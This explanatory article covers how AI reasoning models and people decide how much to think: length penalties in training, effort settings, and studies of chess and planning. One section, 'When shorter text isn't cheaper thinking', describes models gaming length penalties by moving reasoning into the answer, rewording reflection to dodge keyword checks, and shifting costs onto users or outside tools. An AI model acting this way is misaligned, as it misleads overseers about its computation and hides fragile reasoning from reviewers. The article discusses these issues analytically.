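The best reasoning length is 500 tokens at the highest penalty per token, 2,000 at the middle one and 8,000 at the lowest. Going from 500 to 2,000 tokens adds 0.15 for 1,500 more tokens, so it is worthwhile when the penalty is below 0.0001 per token. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 adds only 0.03 for 6,000 more, so it is worthwhile only when the penalty is below 0.000005.

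A user can turn these prices into money. If a million tokens cost $10, the model should use 500 tokens when a correct answer is worth less than 10 cents, 2,000 when it is worth between 10 cents and $2, and 8,000 when it is worth more. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one is worth twice as much, and the thresholds fall to 5 cents and $1.

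Averages can hide what happens on hard questions. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are easy, and the model gets 85% of them right with 500 tokens and all of them with 2,000 or 8,000. On the hard questions it gets 10%, 25% and 40% right at the three lengths, so the overall averages are the same as before. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the best single length is 2,000 tokens, which gives an average score of 0.83. But on hard questions, the average score is 0.32 with 8,000 tokens and only 0.23 with 2,000. A model that used 2,000 tokens for easy questions and 8,000 for hard ones would average about 0.85 overall.

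### Length penalties during training

The most direct way to make a model's reward depend on how much it reasons is a *length penalty*. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the model receives 1 minus a small penalty per token for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) compared 11 rewards by training the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with each. The table gives results for five cases on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and on the harder OlympiadBench.

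| Training reward | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens per answer | OlympiadBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% | 5,553 | 55.3% |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 | 56.2% |
| Length charge on all answers | 68.0% | 561 | 32.5% |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers | 84.4% | 2,255 | 33.2% |
| Adjustable bonus for short correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 | 55.3% |

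Training on correctness alone cut tokens by 26%, so part of the saving needed no penalty for token use. The fixed bonus lowered accuracy by about 4 points on MATH-500 and by 22 points on the harder OlympiadBench. When the researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 59.6%.

The damage from penalising all answers for length has to do with how the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in this study, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When some answers are right and others wrong, the difference in reward between them outweighs a small length penalty. When all of them are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies that difference.

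For example, a group might contain two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, with a penalty of 0.00001 per token. Their rewards differ by only 0.0001, but after the division their scores are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. A penalty a tenth as large would give the same scores. Hard questions produce the most groups in which every answer is wrong, and from those groups the model learns only to write less.

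All eight methods that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers collapsed, meaning that both length and accuracy fell sharply. Only one of the other six methods did. Lee and colleagues report that even a penalty 30 times weaker than the bonus for short correct answers caused a collapse, but this evidence is hard to interpret. Their printed formula for the weak penalties penalizes the shortest wrong answers most, which is the opposite of what their explanation requires. They also describe the scores as growing without limit, but no score in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9. The table also includes a simple length penalty on all answers, which doesn't have the formula problem and did collapse.

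Lee and colleagues' own method is the adjustable bonus in the last row. Only correct answers get the bonus, which compares their length with a target that follows the recent average. The bonus starts small and grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, but shrinks by 5% if accuracy drops by 2 points or more. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the trained model used 79% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest, it used 53% fewer, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The study covers one small model and only a few training runs, so larger models may behave differently.

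Charging only correct answers makes training more stable, but it ignores the cost of wrong answers, which use electricity too. Take the hard questions from the earlier example at a price of 0.00005 per token. If the charge applies to every answer, using 2,000 tokens is worth 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and using 8,000 is worth 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. If it applies only to correct answers, 2,000 tokens are worth 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 and 8,000 are worth 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, so the model learns to use 8,000. The extra 6,000 tokens cost 0.30, twice the value of the extra chance of a correct answer. Another solution might be to charge every answer but stop dividing by the standard deviation, so that a small charge stays small.

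### Charging for only some of the text

A charge on total length falls on useful and useless reasoning alike. *APR* (2026) warns that such penalties may remove steps the model needs. Several methods from 2026 try to charge only for waste, and they identify it in different ways:

- *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counts keywords that signal the model is reconsidering its work. It charges for them according to the complexity of the problem and adds a smaller charge for total length.
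- *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step contributes to the answer and moves the charge towards steps that contribute little.
- *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds a charge only in correct answers that are longer than an efficient answer to the same question. Within the excess part, it charges only for tokens where the model was very unsure what to write next.

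The stepwise method comes closest to measuring the value of computation, but its estimates depend on how the program divides the text into steps. Very short steps distort the estimates, and very long ones mix useful and useless reasoning. One-step estimates can also undervalue a step that helps only in combination with a later one, like the second simulation in the charger example.

The simplest approach can work quite well. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalises a list of "overthinking markers". This shortened reasoning by an average of 9% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 23% in a heavily compressed version of the same model. Average accuracy rose by about 2 points in both cases. Penalising random tokens instead had little effect, which suggests that these particular words help control how long the model keeps reasoning.

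### Token budgets and the choice to answer at once

A budget caps the number of tokens a model can use to reason, with no penalty for each token below the cap. According to *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), the 2025 method s1 enforces a budget while the model is answering, and ThinkPrune lowers the token limit step by step during training. Lowering it gradually gives the model time to learn to reason before it has to use fewer tokens, an opportunity that the early penalty in Breakout removed.

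Users can also state in the prompt how long the model should reason. L1, a 2025 method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, trains a model to follow such instructions. This makes the amount of computation more predictable, but the user has to guess how hard the question is before the model starts.

Alternatively, the model can decide whether to reason at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls this adaptive thinking. A simple factual question may get an immediate answer, while a multi-step mathematics problem leads to longer reasoning. The model can also think again after each result from a tool, such as a web search. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* states that adaptive thinking reliably performs better than a fixed token budget on Claude models.

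The following table compares the main approaches. The percentages come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Approach | What carries a charge | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length charge on all answers | Every reasoning token | Training | 90% fewer tokens, but accuracy 21 points lower (Lee and colleagues) |
| Adjustable bonus for short correct answers | Length, in correct answers only | Training | 62% fewer tokens at similar accuracy (Lee and colleagues) |
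| Charge set against the gain in probability | Every reasoning token | Training | 23–32% fewer tokens than STaR at similar accuracy (De Sabbata and colleagues) |
| Token budget | Nothing up to the limit | Training or use | Limits spending, but may cut off reasoning the model needs |
| Choice between thinking and answering at once | Depends on how the developer trained the model | Use, for each request | Better than a fixed budget on Claude models (AWS) |

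### How users set the effort of current models

Developers of leading models now mostly let users choose a level of effort instead of a number of tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 models accepted a numerical thinking budget (Google Cloud documentation). From Gemini 3 onwards, a "thinking level" sets the maximum depth of reasoning (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*).

Anthropic's *Effort* lists five effort levels for Claude Fable 5.2: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists up to seven levels, from none to max, but not every model accepts all of them. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none", so users can't turn off its reasoning that way.

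The number of tokens a model uses at a given effort level varies with the task. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a model on a low setting still thinks about hard enough problems. OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens for simple tasks at a given level. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking in different models, so Anthropic advises users to retest the settings when they switch models.

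Both companies also let users set a hard limit on total output, including reasoning. If the limit is too low, the model may reach it before writing any of the answer, and the user still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens when first trying these models.

As in the invented example, returns diminish at the highest effort levels. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability by "high", and that "max" costs more than "xhigh", often for only a small improvement. An effort level differs from a price because the user never tells the model what a correct answer is worth. To choose a level well, the user has to measure accuracy and token use at each one on their own tasks, then make the same calculation as in the token-price table.

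### When shorter text isn't cheaper thinking

Tokens are easy to count but only a proxy for the computation used in thinking. A model penalized only for its reasoning can reduce the penalty by moving its working into the visible answer. If a method detects reflection by matching keywords, the model can keep reflecting in different words. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* partly addresses this by also penalizing total length. Lee and colleagues penalized reasoning tokens but reported total tokens, so their 62% reduction can't come from moving text into the answer.

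An agent can also shift costs to somebody else. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks, and how far it continues before returning to the user. At lower effort, the model is more likely to ask the user for information than to spend tokens finding it. A question that saves 5,000 tokens at $10 per million saves 5 cents, but if the person answering it earns $30 an hour and takes a minute, the answer costs 50 cents. De Sabbata and colleagues make a similar point about tools, since a reward that penalizes only token use lets the model make unlimited calls to outside services without penalty.

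A model may also shorten its answers by skipping checks rather than by reasoning more efficiently. The MATH-500 results with the fixed bonus suggest that this can go unnoticed on easy questions, where a model is often right without checking. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring both accuracy and the distribution of lengths on the intended task. They also warn that shorter reasoning can make a model less transparent, because a concise answer may hide fragile reasoning and gives a reviewer less text in which to find mistakes.

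## Measuring whether thinking is spent where it pays

Counting seconds or tokens measures how much an agent computed, but not whether the computation was worthwhile. Suppose one cleaning robot simulates for ten seconds beside a staircase and not at all in an empty corridor, while another simulates for five seconds in each place. Both simulate for ten seconds in total, but the first does all of its simulating where a better movement matters.

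To test whether an agent weighs the benefit of computing against its cost, a tester can estimate how much further computing would improve each decision and compare this with how much the agent actually computes. The tester should also change the cost of computing while keeping the decisions the same. An agent that weighs benefit against cost will compute more where the benefit is larger and less when the cost rises.

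Difficulty is a poor substitute for benefit. The invented figures below are for a language model that can answer at once or reason first:

| Question | Correct at once | Correct after 2,000 tokens | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Hard but solvable | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| Hopeless | 6% | 6% | 0 points |

A model that reasoned in proportion to difficulty would use the most tokens on the hopeless question, where they achieve nothing.

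### Thinking time in online chess

Online chess suits this kind of measurement because a clock records how long players think about each move, and a chess engine can judge the moves. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games people played on Lichess in 2019. They left out the first moves of each game, which players often plan in advance.

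For each position, they ran the engine Stockfish at two depths. A search one move deep stands in for what a player would do without thinking. A search 15 moves deep, which plays above grandmaster level, stands in for the truth. The benefit of computation is

(chance of winning after the best move) − (chance of winning after the shallow search's move),

where the deep search supplies both chances. In one position, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen and allows a forced checkmate, while the deep search finds a queen move that prevents it, so the benefit is large. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

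Players thought for longer when the benefit was larger, under all 11 time limits in the data. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in games with one minute per player and by 6.7 seconds in games with ten. The relationship was fairly weak, with typical rank correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 within one player's game, so most of the variation in thinking time has other causes. It was somewhat stronger among better players.

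A player can't know the benefit before thinking, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They treated the value of each of the five most promising moves as uncertain, with more uncertainty where the two searches disagreed more. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better. It predicted thinking time even in positions where the shallow search had already found the best move, because a player there may have good reason to check. The calculation still assumes the player knows too much, since it uses the deep search to set the uncertainty of each move.

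The researchers used game results to measure how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning. For each combination of time left and advantage on the board, they counted how often players went on to win. Suppose players in an even position win 50% of games with 120 seconds left and 45% with 90 seconds left. Using 30 seconds then lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. In the real data, each extra second lowered the chance more than the one before, and the same number of seconds lowered it more when less time was left.

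This affects how thinking time should grow with its benefit. If the cost were (seconds spent / seconds left)², a player with 100 seconds left should spend up to 10 seconds for a benefit of 0.01 and up to 20 seconds for a benefit of 0.04. With 50 seconds left, both limits would halve. If every second had the same cost, four times the benefit would justify four times the thinking. Players' actual thinking times levelled off as the benefit grew and were longer in games with more time, as expected from the measured cost.

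Given the measured value of clock time, players should have sped up steadily as their clocks ran down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. Their thinking time also depended on the game's time limit, even when the time left, the advantage and the benefit of thinking were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each kind of game and reuse it, which would make their timing partly a habit.

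The chess study shows that players think longer where thinking helps more, but not that they spend the right amount of time. A stricter test would compare the benefit of one more second of thought on different moves. If another second would raise the chance of winning by 0.3 percentage points in one position and 0.1 in another, the player should move time from the second position to the first, even if they already spend more on the first.

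### Paying to see ahead

The chess researchers could measure how long players thought, but not what they thought about. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) made planning visible by turning each step into a mouse click. Participants guided a spider through a web in three moves, gaining or losing money at each. The amounts were $2 or $4 at the first move, $4 or $8 at the second and $24 or $48 at the third, with gains and losses equally likely. These amounts were hidden, and participants paid $1 for each one they clicked to reveal.

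The best place to click is at the end of a path. Suppose there are only two paths. Revealing the last amount on one of them has an even chance of showing a gain, which averages $36. If it shows a loss, the player can take the other path, which is worth $0 on average. The click therefore improves the choice by an average of $18. Revealing an amount at the first move improves it by only $1.50.

The researchers found the best strategy by solving the metalevel decision problem. The strategy starts with the final destinations and stops as soon as one shows +$48. If all the destinations are visible and one is better than the rest, it goes there. If several tie for best, it works backwards from them until one path is better than the others.

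They then built a tutor to teach this strategy. After each click, the program compared the value of that click with the value of the best one available. It made participants wait after a poor choice and highlighted what they should have clicked. About 150 people trained in three groups, then played without feedback. A score of 0 is what choosing a path at random would earn, and 100 is the best possible:

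| Training | Test score | Trials that began with a final destination |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 77.0 | 66.1% |
| Feedback on the path chosen | 73.5 | 64.5% |
| Feedback on the clicks | 94.4 | 97.7% |

The tutor's advantage over practice alone was 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In a statistical analysis, all of this advantage was explained by participants looking at final destinations first.

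The benefit carried over to a harder flight-planning task, with five steps and clicks that cost three times as much. People who trained with the tutor scored 74.6, compared with 57.5 after practice alone and 57.0 after feedback on their paths. In another experiment, people trained with the tutor scored 81.2 on the flight task a day later.

These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically direct their thinking to where it is most useful. After practice alone, participants still began about a third of trials by revealing something less useful. They probably hadn't discovered the strategy of working backwards, or hadn't realised how much better it was. Mental effort that the $1 price leaves out is a less likely explanation, because people who had trained with the tutor kept working backwards in the test, when nothing penalised them for clicking elsewhere.

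The experiments don't isolate how people respond to price, because the flight task tripled the price of a click but also changed the number of steps, the amounts and the story.

### Giving people the strategy as a flowchart

A strategy that a computer finds by solving a metalevel problem can be too complicated for a person to follow. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents a program that turns such strategies into flowcharts. The program collects many examples of the strategy in use, groups similar ones, and looks for the largest set of groups that a simple and effective rule can describe. The rule may leave out the strategy's more unusual decisions.

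The researchers tested flowcharts for three kinds of planning problem, and people planned better with them in all three experiments. In a fourth experiment, the flowcharts helped more than training that gave people feedback on their performance and told them the right decision after each mistake. Teaching people how to decide was also more useful than correcting their decisions in the spider game.

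Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the approach could help with choices such as investments. They illustrate this with a table of products that have different returns, fees and lock-in periods. For an investor who cares most about returns, an efficient strategy is to check returns first, then check fees and lock-in periods only for products that still look promising.

A taught strategy can fail if it was derived from an inaccurate model of the world. For example, if large rewards usually came early, teaching people to look at the end first would waste clicks. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies from Biased Models* addresses this by treating the model as uncertain. Its tutor improved people's decisions even when the model was too biased for ordinary tutors to work.

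### When the odds are unknown too

Players of the spider game know which amounts are possible and how likely each one is. But an agent often doesn't know the odds and can learn them only by trying its options. It then has to decide which option to try and how far to plan ahead. Godara and Alemán (2024) model both decisions together in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*.

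The agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. Without computing, it values each situation by assuming it will keep choosing the option that looks best there until the task ends. Each computation works out what could follow from trying one option, and has a fixed cost.

For example, suppose option A has succeeded three times and failed twice, so the agent estimates its success rate at 4/7. Option B is untried, with an estimate of 1/2, and ten tries remain. Sticking with A would bring 5.71 successes on average. Trying B once and then sticking with whichever option looks better would bring 6.07. The agent can find this advantage only by computing what could follow from trying B, so the computation is worth up to 0.36 successes.

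Godara and Alemán prove that, in this kind of task, the best policy never computes unless doing so changes its next action. In their simulations, agents penalized more for computing tried uncertain options less and repeated their choices more. People showed the same changes in earlier experiments when they were under time pressure or had to keep something else in mind.

The match is suggestive, but it depends on the agent's default behavior. Here the agent must compute before it has a reason to choose anything but the option that looks best, so penalizing computation more heavily reduces exploration. If people's default were to try whatever is unfamiliar, thinking less could make them explore more. The earlier findings would also fit a person who repeats their last choice when distracted.

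The model makes more specific predictions that could help separate these accounts. Agents with low computing costs should compute most when successes are rare, and agents with high costs when successes are common. Godara and Alemán ran no new experiment with people, so they did not test these predictions.

### Token use in reasoning models

The number of reasoning tokens a language model uses is a natural measure of its effort. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, drawn from seven kinds of task. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, both within each kind of task and between kinds. This shows that the models' effort follows the difficulty people experience, but not that either group spends its effort well, because effort on a hard problem can be wasted if the problem is beyond their ability to solve.

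Checking whether longer reasoning leads to more correct answers can also be misleading. Silicon Canals, a news site, reported on a chess study in which players with more time overall made better moves, but the moves they thought about longest within a game tended to be worse. Players choose when to stop thinking, and they stop quickly when a good move is obvious.

The same can happen with a model. Suppose it gets 95% of easy questions right using 500 tokens each, and 50% of hard ones right using 4,000. Its long answers are wrong more often, but the extra reasoning is very useful if the model would get only 20% of the hard questions right with 500 tokens.

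Researchers have to control the length of reasoning to find out whether length itself does harm. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models different reasoning budgets on tasks designed to expose failures. On some tasks, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. For example, when simple counting questions included irrelevant figures, Claude models of the time were more likely to be distracted by them if they reasoned longer. These tasks show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary use. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* provides some evidence from training, where discouraging certain reflective words shortened reasoning and slightly raised average accuracy.

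Unlike the agent in the metalevel decision problem, a language model can't simply ignore a computation that turns out to be useless. Each token it writes affects the tokens that follow, so an irrelevant calculation can change the answer. Further reasoning can therefore make the answer worse, and the model should sometimes stop even when there is no penalty for using more tokens.

A tester can measure how much reasoning helps by interrupting a model at several points on each of many questions and asking for an answer each time. If accuracy stops rising after 1,000 tokens but the model usually continues to 3,000, about two-thirds of its reasoning is wasted. The tester can then tell the model that each token carries a penalty and check whether it cuts the wasted part first.

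### How much a fitted cost can explain

Researchers often can't observe what thinking costs a person, so they choose the cost that best fits the person's behaviour. This can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Suppose the nth second of thought improves a decision by 10/n points. Stopping after 5 seconds is optimal if each second costs between 1.67 and 2 points, and stopping after 20 seconds is optimal if each costs just under 0.5. Someone who always stops after 5 seconds out of habit would therefore also look optimal.

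Researchers can test the fitted cost by using it to predict behaviour in a new situation. If the stakes double, the nth second of thinking improves the decision by 20/n points. The person who stopped after 5 seconds should then think for 10 or 11, whereas someone following a fixed time limit or a habit would stop after 5 again.

*Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) sets out a stricter procedure, which applies bounded optimality to people. The researcher specifies the person's processing limits, the environment and the goal, then chooses the best program without using the behaviour to be explained.

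In one experiment, people looked at six strings of four letters and decided whether all of them were words. Three payment schemes gave different weights to speed and accuracy. The model predicted that people would look at each string for longer when accuracy paid more, and they did. The researchers adjusted one quantity, the amount of noise in what the eyes take in, to fit the data, but they did the same for rival versions of the model. Versions that left out some or all of the delays in human vision and eye movement fitted less well, even at their best-fitting noise levels.

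More than one explanation may still fit the data well. In another experiment, people had to respond to a tone by speaking and to a visual pattern by pressing a button. Responses are slower when two such tasks overlap, and many psychologists thought this was because the mind can select only one response at a time. Lewis and colleagues compared the best program for a mind with that limit to the best program for a mind without it. Both programs produced the slowing, so the slowing alone doesn't show that the limit exists, but the limit explained the exact response times better.

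A researcher who is free to choose which goal to attribute to people can explain even more behaviour than one who is free to choose the cost of computation. In one puzzle, people see four cards showing A, K, 7 and 2, and choose which to turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The right choice is A and 2, but many people choose A and 7. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that choosing A and 7 is reasonable if people are trying to gain information in a world where the properties in such rules are rare. They may be right, but their explanation needs separate evidence that people have this goal and expect these properties to be rare.

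The works in this table differ in how much freedom they leave:

| Work | Set independently of the behaviour | Adjusted or left free | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russek and colleagues, chess | Benefit from the engine, price from win rates | A factor for converting the engine's computing time into human thinking time | Different shapes for the price of time |
| Callaway and colleagues, spider game | Price of a click, amounts and best strategy | Nothing in the test score | Other ways of training people |
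| Godara and Alemán, unknown odds | How the agent plans and what it does by default | Cost of a computation | A simpler exploration rule, in simulation |
| Lewis and colleagues, word task | Payments and processing delays | Visual noise | Models without some or all of the delays |

The chess results are hard to reconcile with players spending a fixed time on every move, because thinking time varied with the benefit of thinking under every time limit. Simple heuristics are harder to rule out. Under Hick's law, people generally take longer to choose when they have more options, but each added option adds less time. Russek and colleagues accept that this could explain why thinking time levelled off, but say it wouldn't explain why players took longer in games with longer time limits.

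They also don't claim that players calculate costs and benefits. A player who thinks longer whenever two moves look equally good would often spend time in the right places, and people might use this rule to approximate the best policy. To detect the rule, a tester needs cases where it gives the wrong answer, such as giving the cleaning robot a choice between two identical corridors to the same charger. Comparing the corridors can't improve the choice, so a robot that estimates the benefit of computing should pick one at once, while a robot that simulates whenever its options are close will keep comparing them.
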